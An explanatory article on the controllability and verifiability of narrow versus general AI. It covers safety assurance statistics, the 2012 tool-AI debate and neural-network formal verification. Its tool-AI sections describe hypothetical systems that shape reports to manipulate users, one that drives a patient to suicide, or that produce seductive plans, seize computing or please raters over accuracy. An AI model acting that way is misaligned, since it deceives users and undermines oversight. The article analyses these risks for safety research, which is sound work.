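# Controllability and Verifiability of Narrow and General AI Systems

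## What do narrow, general, control and verification mean?

An AI system is controllable to the extent that people can direct, correct and stop it. It is verifiable to the extent that anyone can show that it behaves as it should. Engineers expect both properties of aircraft and nuclear reactors, but researchers disagree about which kinds of AI can have them. Some hold that people can check and control narrow systems, which perform a single task such as playing Go or predicting the shape of a protein. They hold that people cannot do the same for general systems, which can take on almost any mental task, especially once those systems outperform the people who judge them. Others answer that narrow systems often go unchecked too, that people can check a general system's work without understanding the system, or that control does not depend on complete verification.

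### Generality, autonomy and capability

A narrow AI system does one task or a small family of tasks. A general system handles most kinds of cognitive task, including ones its makers did not train it for. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes the two by how predictable they are. A top chess program may play a move that no human could foresee, but it will only play chess, so its scope and behaviour are predictable even though its results are not. A general system can surprise its makers in its results, scope and behaviour. For example, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-4 to generate text, and it acquired abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended.

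Aguirre separates generality from autonomy, which is how far a system acts without outside direction, and from capability (Aguirre's word is "intelligence"), which is how well it performs the tasks it takes on. In the essay *Keep The Future Human*, the chapter on what to build instead of AGI, *Engineering the future*, gives the examples of an auction-bidding bot, a small language model and DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, applies the same scheme to the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, a robotic lawn mower and a future self-driving car that outdrives every human.

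| System | Generality | Autonomy | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | Low | High | Low |
| Small language model | High | Low | Low |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| AlphaGo | Low | Intermediate | Superhuman at Go |
| Self-driving car better than any human (hypothetical) | Low | High | High |
| General "oracle" that only answers questions | High | Low | High |
| Frontier agent (a leading language model with tools, working through long jobs by itself) | High | High | High |

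Song and colleagues judge AlphaFold and the lawn mower easy to control, and systems that are high on all three axes the hardest to control. They rate the self-driving car's risk of loss of control as negligible because its generality is low. The car can still be unsafe, since it could hit a pedestrian without a loss of control in this sense.

Other researchers have made similar distinctions without sharing Aguirre's aim of keeping anyone from building the full combination. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes it, grades performance and generality separately and considers autonomy apart from both. A system's performance is "competent" if it is better than half of people and "superhuman" if it is better than all of them. By that measure, according to *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), AlphaGo is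 superhuman at Go and below competent at everything else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AlphaGo low in generality and intermediate in autonomy.

All three properties come in degrees, and they are not independent. Aguirre notes that even driving, which seems like a narrow task, requires wide knowledge of the world to be done reliably enough to be safe. He also concedes that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Autonomy also depends partly on deployment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have a very different profile once developers give it other tools or put it in another environment.

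### Why a tool need not be narrow

Tool AI informs or assists people who make the decisions. An agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. They differ in autonomy, whereas "narrow" describes scope. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Both programs could have the same scope and be equally good at picking stocks. A tool can be general, such as an oracle that answers any question, and an agent can be narrow, such as a bidding bot.

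The debate often merges these concepts. Aguirre's glossary defines tool AI as a combination of general-purpose AI, narrow AI and guaranteed control. Tool AI is then controllable by definition, and the open question is whether anyone can build it. Song and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does most cognitive work as well as humans, then add that this implies high autonomy. But a system may be able to do a job without its owners letting it act alone. It is clearer to use AGI to mean a general system at about human level or above across most cognitive work, and to ask about its autonomy separately.

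*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the research and found no standard definition of "agent" either. OpenAI's definition stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that runs unattended through a fixed sequence of steps might count as an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

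### Control, specification, verification and validation

Control is people's ability to direct, correct and stop what a system does. In engineering, it usually takes the form of a loop in which someone or something monitors the running system and intervenes when it strays. Verification shows that a system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Validation shows that the specification captures what people need. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but validation cannot because it compares the specification with the world.

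Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of a system that can be verified against its specification even though the specification is the wrong one. A company worried about racial bias in an AI system that makes decisions about people removes race from the data. An engineer can verify the specification "race is not an input" by looking at the inputs. Yet the system may pick up a substitute for race, such as the postal code, and keep producing biased decisions.

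The specification is easy to write for some systems. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes systems whose correct output has a formal definition, such as chess programs and autopilots, from systems such as language models, whose output a person has to interpret. People can agree on whether a model has named the capital of France correctly, but they have no comparable test for whether an answer is fair. For general systems, the difficulty therefore begins before verification, with stating what correct behaviour would be. People can still state particular properties precisely. One of Aguirre's examples is that a human can shut the program down.

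Honesty (saying what one believes) is harder to specify than truthfulness (saying what is true). Sifakis writes dishonesty as a formula in which the system says *p* and knows that *p* is false. The output shows only whether the system said *p*. Checking whether it knew that *p* was false requires some access to what it holds to be true, and Song and colleagues observe that researchers have such access in some cases but not others.

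### Three kinds of evidence

Verifying a system yields a claim about everything it will do under stated conditions. Output checking tests one answer or action and makes no claim about the system that produced it. If a program proposes a delivery schedule, a simple checker can confirm that no driver is in two places at once, however the schedule was produced. Bloomfield and Rushby make this point about plans, software and physical designs. Statistical testing falls between proof about a system and a check on one output. It samples a system's behaviour to infer a failure rate.

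Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a given range, including those nobody thought to try. Song and colleagues describe it as giving a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions. The specification has to be right, the mathematical description has to match the program that actually runs, and any claim about effects in the world needs an accurate model of that part of the world. In 2025 Song and colleagues judged that available methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. Some guarantees do exist for small neural networks, so Sifakis's stronger claim that neural networks can only be tested goes too far. Bloomfield and Rushby object that guarantees of robustness have scaled only to relatively simple systems.

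Let *p* be the chance that a system fails on any one trial, and let the trials be independent. The chance of seeing *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* that remains plausible at the 95% level after *n* trials without a failure. For small *p*, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this rule of three very accurate for large *n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples above 30. With 95% confidence, a surgeon who has performed 100 operations without complications can rule out only a complication rate above about 3%.

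A tester therefore needs about three million trials without a failure to support a claim of at most one failure in a million. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to roughly 4.7 million. A computer may produce three million answers quickly, but somebody has to judge them. At one minute per answer, that would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

The bound also holds only under certain conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby list several: the trials must be drawn at random from the conditions of actual use, the judge of success and failure must be correct, and the future must resemble the past. If the judge misses half of all failures, the true bound is twice what the rule gives. If the developer updates the software, the old trials tested a different system. If users deliberately search for an input that defeats a chatbot's safeguards, their inputs are not random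 draws from the conditions the tester sampled. Bloomfield and Rushby add that typical benchmarks for AI systems are not statistically valid tests.

Output checking avoids the problem of sampling because it examines the actual answer someone is about to use. It requires a sound checker that tests for what matters and runs before the output can cause harm. Finding one output correct, such as today's schedule, is not by itself evidence that later outputs will be correct.

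### A guarantee as a number with a reason

Aguirre, writing for Keep The Future Human, defines a guarantee as a number for the probability of something happening, together with a reason to believe that number. "We tested it extensively" is not a guarantee because it doesn't include a number. Neither is a figure of one in a million, unless a proof, a valid sample or an understanding of the design supports it. Aguirre models this definition on fields where engineers publish expected accident rates and defend them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

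In commercial aviation, the limit is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby derive it from the requirement that no such failure should be expected in the operational life of all aircraft of a type, which comes to between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes. Nobody could establish that rate by testing. After *n* hours without failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is only about 50%, so even that level of confidence in a billion hours of flight would take a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. By the rule of three, 95% confidence in the failure rate would take three times as long.

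In aviation, engineers examine how an aircraft's systems work and how they were built until they have grounds to believe that few or no faults remain. Testing without failure then justifies much more confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that an assessor who is already 95% confident that a design has no faults can, after *n* hours without failure, expect ten times *n* more. If a new fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of such testing are enough to begin with, and each year of service without failure supports the next.

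Nuclear plants add layers of control. An operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe range, and a separate shutdown system stops it when it crosses safety limits. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety. The other two are carefully engineered, but they contribute to safety mainly by making shutdowns rare.

The aviation route requires an understanding of the design that Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning systems at present, because the systems' behaviour emerges from training examples and their inner workings are hard to inspect in detail. They therefore favour the nuclear arrangement, which places simpler and better-understood guards around an AI component that nobody fully trusts. The more harm a system could do, the more assurance it needs. They tentatively class one failure in a thousand as weak assurance,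 one in a million as modest and one in a billion as strong, and suggest one in a trillion for systems that could threaten humanity's existence.

### The two claims in dispute

Aguirre claims that narrow systems are more controllable because their predictable scope lets people check them. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a more practical version of this argument, saying that analysts can work out the hazards of a single-function system from its function and operating environment, whereas for a general-purpose language model they would have to consider every function that anyone might ask of it, in every setting. But checking a system takes more than listing its hazards, and Bloomfield and Rushby also say that the learned parts of even single-purpose systems are likely to lack specifications, which leaves little beyond statistical observation. Many single-purpose products also now contain a general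 model. Restricting a language model to giving medical advice, for example, removes some hazards but doesn't make the model any easier to inspect.

The other claim is that guarantees of quality and honesty weaken as a system nears and passes human ability. It concerns the capability gap, which is how much more capable a system is than its overseer, the person or system that judges its work. Aguirre argues that superhuman general AI is inherently uncontrollable because people cannot control what they can neither understand nor predict. Song and colleagues make the less absolute claim that human operators' speed, expertise and attention naturally limit what they can control. They cite Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems, under which a controller generally must be at least as complex as what it controls.

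The implications of that law depend on what the controller has to achieve. A reactor's shutdown system can be far simpler than the plant, because it only has to recognise a few danger signs and bring the plant to one safe state. AlphaGo raises a similar difficulty for Aguirre's argument from unpredictability, because its opponents cannot foresee its moves, yet it still only plays Go. Capability above the human level therefore does not by itself put a system beyond control.

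## Why was tool AI thought easier to control, and what was the reply?

Even a very capable general system might be easy to control if it only gave advice. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument to the Singularity Institute, a research charity that worked on making future superhuman AI safe and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He developed it in a phone call and a long email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, and the two agreed to publish their discussion (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The best-known version, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), came a year later and explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors.

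The institute expected AGI to be an agent that maximises a utility function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is. It hoped to find an acceptable formula and prove that the system would follow it. Karnofsky thought this far too risky. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that the system was safe. A proof would show only that the design met the formal definition of safety, and that definition might not match what the programmers meant, or might match it and still be a mistake. The system might also have a faulty picture of the world. He wanted AI that people could try out and correct as they went along.

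### Google Maps as the model

Karnofsky proposed building AGI to work like Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program plans routes far better than its user, but the user stays in charge because the program does not drive the car. Karnofsky wrote the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions.

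| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | From the existing data *D*, calculate which action *A* would maximise *P* | The same calculation |
| Step 2 | Summarise the calculation for the user: what *A* is, what it would probably lead to on the way, and which other actions score well | Carry out *A* |

Because step 1 is identical, the tool can be as general and capable as the agent. In the emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky sketched the tool as a program that turns the user's request into a scoring formula, predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data, and reports the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. Only the prediction function would have to do something that people and computers could not yet do. He compared this advance to arithmetic, where machines overtook people very quickly once programmers knew how to write the procedure down, without the machines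 rewriting their own code.

Karnofsky expected no trickery from step 2 because of how the tool is structured. It uses *P* to score the actions under consideration, but doesn't score what it displays. It prints a summary simply because it is programmed to. It may misread a question and rank the wrong action first, but that is an ordinary error. Deliberate deception would require some quantity that rises when the user is fooled, and Karnofsky's tool has none. If more data would improve the answer, the tool can recommend collecting it and leave the decision to the user.

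He also argued that nearly all the software he knew of worked this way or easily could, including search engines, the chess program Rybka and IBM's quiz program Watson, which could display its top answers and their scores without speaking any of them. He suspected, though not with high confidence, that any intelligent system must consider and score possible actions before taking one. If so, programmers could always leave out the instruction to act.

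However, he told Tallinn that the tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever they wanted, and that he worried more about a person using it to seize power than about the program itself. He expected it to be safe in the hands of someone well-meaning who accepted checks from other people.

Tallinn replied that the prediction function was the part that worried him. They had defined the tool as an AGI, so that function contained every hard problem about AGI. If a user asked whether a very complicated program would ever halt, for example, what would stop the search for an answer from having side effects, such as taking over more computing power? Karnofsky answered that prediction is a calculation like any other, and that people routinely work out the consequences of an action without performing it.

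Tallinn also pointed out how little separates a tool from an agent. A programmer could write a short loop that keeps asking the tool which data to send over the internet to achieve some goal, and then sends it. Karnofsky conceded that this would probably turn the tool into a powerful agent. Tallinn argued that the tool was either a narrow system, safe because it fell well below human level at something crucial such as programming or predicting people, or a general oracle that looked safe only because he and Karnofsky kept picturing it planning routes. Karnofsky denied that it had to be narrow. They ended far apart on the odds, with Tallinn giving a chance of less than 10%, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be such a tool, have no side effects and never help anyone build another kind of AGI.

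### Four parts that nobody had explained

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had already argued that a question-answering AI needs goals "in order to decide how to think", because finding good answers among all possible ones takes a powerful search. Karnofsky found this vague, according to *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 repost of that part of his essay. Ordinary software also searches, and it works as a tool.

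*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) gave the fuller answer. Yudkowsky wrote that "show the user a plan" is a clear instruction to a person, but a programmer has to turn it into mathematics, which sounds less innocent. For example, the program might have to choose the explanation that most increases the match between the user's beliefs and reality. He also called four parts of Karnofsky's sketch magical, meaning only that nobody had yet said how they would work. These were the part that understands what the user wants, the model of the world, the planner, and the part that explains the plan to the user.

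A route finder is far from a general planning system. Karnofsky's sketch loops through every possible action, but even Google Maps cannot examine every route. Yudkowsky would have started from A\*, a standard search method that ranks each partial route by its length so far, *g*, plus an estimate *h* of the distance remaining. If the estimate is never too high, A\* finds the shortest route, and a faster variant that ranks routes by *g* + *w* × *h*, with a weight *w* above 1, is guaranteed to find one at most *w* times as long. With *w* = 1.2, the route is at most 20% longer than the shortest. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how far the present state of medicine is from a cure for cancer. A general planner would return whichever good-looking plan its search happened to find, so the plan would depend on quirks of the search as well as the user's wishes.

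Yudkowsky's strongest objection to Karnofsky's case is about the tool explaining its recommendations, since the tool's safety depends on a person judging its report. Suppose Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and someone asks why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations with a numerical rating at the end of each. Or suppose an oracle supplies a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. In 2012 people could not even verify that the protein would fold into the predicted shape. AlphaFold has since made that easier to check, but the shape alone would not show that the protein cures anything. A user who approves such a plan has to trust it, so the approval adds little protection.

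### When the program chooses its words for their effect

Adding clarity to the objective is a natural way to get plans people can understand, but it makes the program's score depend on what happens in the user's mind, so the program can raise its score by influencing what the user thinks. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is unavoidable and close, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will then commit suicide, which removes the disease at no cost.

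In that example the formula rewards a report whose predictions come true. Rewarding good outcomes instead could favour a false report, if believing it would lead the user to do what the formula counts as good. Rewarding the user's happiness could favour a report that persuades the user to take drugs. Yudkowsky wanted to show that each obvious wording of the objective has a flaw its author would not notice, though he did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

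Karnofsky answered in the comments with a design meant to avoid the problem. The program would compute a plan, and a fixed procedure that maximises nothing would print it in a readable form. A second fixed procedure would answer questions about the plan's effects. People would study the output, adjust the program until the plans looked safe, and carry them out by other means. They would automate more only after a long run of good results.

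Yudkowsky doubted that any fixed procedure could explain a program's plans. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. The program's report will mention the music if the program includes the information that music matters to people. A report that listed every consequence would never end, so the program has to select the relevant ones, and selecting them well requires much of the same knowledge of human values that the institute wanted to build into agents.

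Karnofsky pointed out that he could not read Google Maps' internal calculations either, but its map still made the result clear. Yudkowsky countered with the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like. The leading entries blended a hundred or more models, and he thought it would be much harder to learn why such a blend recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for that, and neither man produced evidence. Another commenter came closer to the real difference, noting that Google's designers had worked out beforehand that a line on a map explains a route well. A general tool would have to find its own way to explain each new kind of answer, and would need a standard for what makes an explanation useful.

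*Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) likewise argues that users would depend on the tool's summary of a plan, which may leave out the one downside that matters. If a superhuman tool were asked to prevent human suffering and produced a catastrophic plan, the plan would read as instructions to fund this laboratory, email that politician and type these commands, not as "kill everyone". Armstrong called the ability to summarise "nearly the entirety of the problem". People could not choose among several candidate summaries either, because they would not know what was being summarised. Practice on toy problems and spot checks would help somewhat, and Armstrong rated the tool slightly safer than a free agent.

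He also argued that a tool would tend to produce seductive plans, because a plan that people abandon halfway achieves little and scores badly, so the highest-scoring plans are ones that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. Whether this follows depends on what the program scores. Karnofsky's tool looks for the action *a* with the highest E[*P* | people carry out *a*], where E[*P* | *x*] is the score that the program expects given *x*. A program that takes account of its own influence looks for the report *r* with the highest E[*P* | the user reads *r*], and a misleading report can get the highest score. The two formulas look similar in code, and a developer could accidentally switch from one to the other just by ranking plans on how likely users are to complete them.

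Karnofsky's formula removes the incentive to mislead, but the tool can still recommend a disastrous plan without deception if *P* ignores something people care about and the summary doesn't cover it.

### Oracles and answers that are cheap to check

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed oracles at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the essayist Gwern summarises that discussion in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Users can sometimes benefit from an oracle without trusting it, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take enormous effort, but multiplying them back together takes a moment. The same is true of the Rubik's Cube, Yudkowsky's example of a hard search. By his account, researchers took about 30 years to get from the first attempts to a program that solves any position in 20 moves or fewer, but anyone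 can test a proposed solution by turning the cube.

When checking every answer is impractical, users can check a random sample. By the rule of three, however, even 300 good answers in a row rule out only an error rate above about 1%. Sampling can detect an oracle that is often wrong, as long as the checkers can recognise a bad answer, but it gives little protection when a single unchecked answer could do irreversible harm.

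Bostrom also listed dangers that remain even when an oracle can only answer questions. As it learns more about the world, it may come to understand its limits differently. It might steer users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. And people might misuse a perfectly obedient oracle, which also worried Karnofsky. Steering users and changing the world presuppose a score that carries over from one question to the next. Karnofsky had excluded such a score by design, and he complained that earlier writers on oracles always pictured an agent locked in a box. Such a score is harder to exclude when a system is trained on feedback. Chatbot developers commonly adjust their models according to how people rate the answers, which rewards whatever pleases the raters, whether or not it is accurate.

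### Where each argument holds

Karnofsky's argument works well for route finders, and nothing in Yudkowsky's reply undermines it there. The driver's aim is simple to state, human designers decided how to present the answer, the program does not choose routes for their effect on the driver's beliefs, and the driver discovers a bad route within the hour. Even so, some problems cannot be detected by looking at a single route. Gwern notes that when many drivers follow the same app, they change the traffic, and individually sensible routes can together make an area worse to drive in. This is a common complaint about Google Maps and Waze in Los Angeles.

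The driver is protected because they can judge the output and nothing tunes it to their reaction. A program can be a tool without meeting either condition, and neither condition is quite the same as being narrow. YouTube's recommender does one job and only makes suggestions, but according to Gwern the company moved it from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from the results of its choices. For a recommender, those results are what viewers do. By contrast, when a fully general system factors a number, the user can check the answer in seconds.

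A general planner would have difficulty meeting either condition. People would most want its advice in fields where they could not produce the plan themselves, and they would often struggle to judge the plan in those fields. The planner would also need a general way to make itself understood, and the easiest way to build that is to train the planner on how people respond.

Yudkowsky's reply has limits. He showed that Karnofsky had not specified a safe general planner, but not that doing so was impossible. He allowed that a superhuman oracle with humanly readable reasoning was conceivable, though hard to achieve. Most of his objections also apply equally to agents. An agent, too, must understand its user's aim, model the world and search for plans, and it then acts without showing anyone the result. Given the same planner, a tool is safer than an agent by the amount of harm a human reviewer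 would prevent. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not made much progress in stating precisely what such a review gains.

### How the 2012 predictions fared

Karnofsky had called the tool the right default picture of how AGI would work. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky was considering only software with a screen. A car applies stability control without the driver's approval, factory robots do not display suggestions to workers, and high-frequency trading programs place orders in microseconds. He thought software is made to wait for human input mainly where that input is still worth the delay.

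Within a few years, Karnofsky had moved closer to his critics' view. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2016, he recalled suspecting that the tool/agent distinction explained why so few computer scientists backed the institute. But when Bostrom's book appeared, he saw no AI researchers answer it with that argument. He had also learned more about the technology. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and deep learning seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

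Capable language models reopened the question. Gwern, who argues that agents will outcompete tools, thought the danger of a tool developing agent-like planning internally was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. People who revisited the debate in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, disagreed about who had been right. Some thought Karnofsky had foreseen systems that wait for a request and answer it. Others sided with his critics, since companies were already hurrying to turn those systems into agents. A few thought both sides had been wrong, because the models were far more general than the advocates of tools expected and much less agent-like than the institute expected.

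The models also did well at one of Yudkowsky's four unexplained parts. ChatGPT usually understood what people meant by everyday requests, although nobody had written down a formula for human wishes. Karnofsky's expectation that a tool could explain its advice has held up less well. His tool was supposed to report the calculation behind its advice, but a language model contains no ready-made list of scored actions to print. Developers can still decide whether a model's output goes to a screen or straight to a machine that executes it.

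## What can be proved about a narrow system?

Karnofsky distrusted proofs that a general system was safe, but a computer can prove some properties of a small neural network that does one job. These proofs are the strongest evidence that narrow systems can be easier to check than general ones. But they cover only properties that someone can write down precisely, and engineers have verified few of the narrow systems now in use.

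### Bounds and splits

A neural network is a long formula. Its inputs pass through layers of units, and each unit multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant. In many networks, the unit then applies a function called ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. A unit is active when it passes its sum on and inactive when it outputs zero.

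To verify such a network, an engineer chooses an input region, meaning a range for each input, and an output property that should hold throughout the region. A program called a verifier then looks for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the property. It may find one, prove that there is none, or run out of time.

Consider a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. It has two ReLU units, *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), and one output, *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂. The property to be proved is that *y* is at most 3. Testing cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs.

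Bound propagation passes the whole input range through the network at once. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between −2 and 2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2. *h*₂ has the same bounds, so *y* ≤ 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method treats the two units as independent. In fact, *h*₁ reaches 2 only when *x*₂ is 1, and *h*₂ reaches 2 only when *x*₂ is −1.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into easier cases and bounding each one. Once the verifier has fixed which units are active, *y* is an ordinary sum with no ReLUs.

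| Active units | Formula for *y* | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₁ | 2 |
| *h*₁ only | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 |
| *h*₂ only | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Every input falls into one of these cases, so *y* never exceeds 2 and the property holds. If the engineer had asked for *y* ≤ 1.5, the verifier could have returned the counterexample *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0, where *y* is 2.

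Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Many current verifiers enclose each ReLU between straight lines. For *z* between −2 and 2, ReLU(*z*) is at most *z*/2 + 1. Applying this bound to both units gives *y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1, which simplifies to *x*₁ + 2. That is at most 3, so the verifier can prove the original property without any splits. Linear bounds do better here because they express each unit in terms of the inputs, which lets the *x*₂ terms cancel. The verifier would still have to split to prove *y* ≤ 2.5.

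### How the work grows

Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2ⁿ cases. The example has four cases, but a network with 300 units has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many for any computer to check one by one.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can confirm a counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But every other problem whose solutions are quick to confirm, including many in scheduling and logic, can be recast as a question about a ReLU network. A method that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on all of those problems too, and nobody knows whether such a method exists. NP-completeness does not show that the running time must grow exponentially, and it concerns the hardest networks, which may be unlike the ones engineers want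 to check.

In practice, the program doesn't have to check most of the cases. Katz and colleagues often found that once their program had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds determined the rest. Given enough time, such a program always reaches an answer for a ReLU network on a bounded region, whereas no procedure can answer every question about arbitrary programs.

### Collision avoidance for drones

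Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small neural networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues wanted to check a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, but they worried about its size because certified aircraft electronics have little memory. They replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

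Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

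Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if the system had passed every one, and the encounters had been a random sample of real traffic, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of only about two per million encounters.

Katz and colleagues' verifier, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each unit by two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after. It allows the two variables to violate the ReLU relation temporarily, repairs these violations as it searches for a counterexample, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times.

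Reluplex checked ten properties. It proved six for every network it checked them on, including two stating that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. A seventh limited the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, which took about four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a property about strong turns. It disproved another property by finding a situation in which a network would change its advice instead of repeating it or advising "clear of conflict".

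The remaining property was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when a much slower aircraft is far away. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. Verification had worked, but the specification required something the designers did not need. The counterexamples helped with validation by prompting them to re-examine the specification.

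Verifiers have since become much faster. Researchers extended the first four properties to all 45 networks, which makes 186 problems when the other six properties are included. In a 2026 competition with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three programs solved all 186. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

### The 2026 competition

That competition is the field's annual test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran 13 verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. If two verifiers disagreed, the one that reported the property false had to produce an input that violated it.

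α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won in 2026. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also won in 2025.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
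|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% of problems counted as solved includes 1,182 in which the verifier showed that the property was false. The verifier proved that the property held in only 59% of all problems. Almost a third of the problems came from the sentence filters, which are tiny, and without them the share solved is 91%. The participants also voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track, so the 94% is not an estimate for neural networks in general.

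Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN once, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a penalty. Its developers wrote it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a general system did much of the work of building one of the best tools for checking narrow systems.

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems. Each proof shows that the network's label for one chosen picture stays the same however certain pixels change within a fixed range. Depending on the problem, the number of pixels allowed to change was between one and all 150,528. The proofs do not cover any other picture or show that VGG16 usually labels pictures correctly.

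The vision transformers are more like today's language models, which are also transformers. The benchmark's designers made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible, and the models label only about 60% of test pictures correctly. Verification programs had to determine whether a picture's label could change if every colour value moved by at most 1/255 of its range, which is too little for a person to notice. α,β-CROWN proved that the label could not change in 123 of the 200 cases, though the designers had left out cases that a basic method could verify. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs need confirmation.

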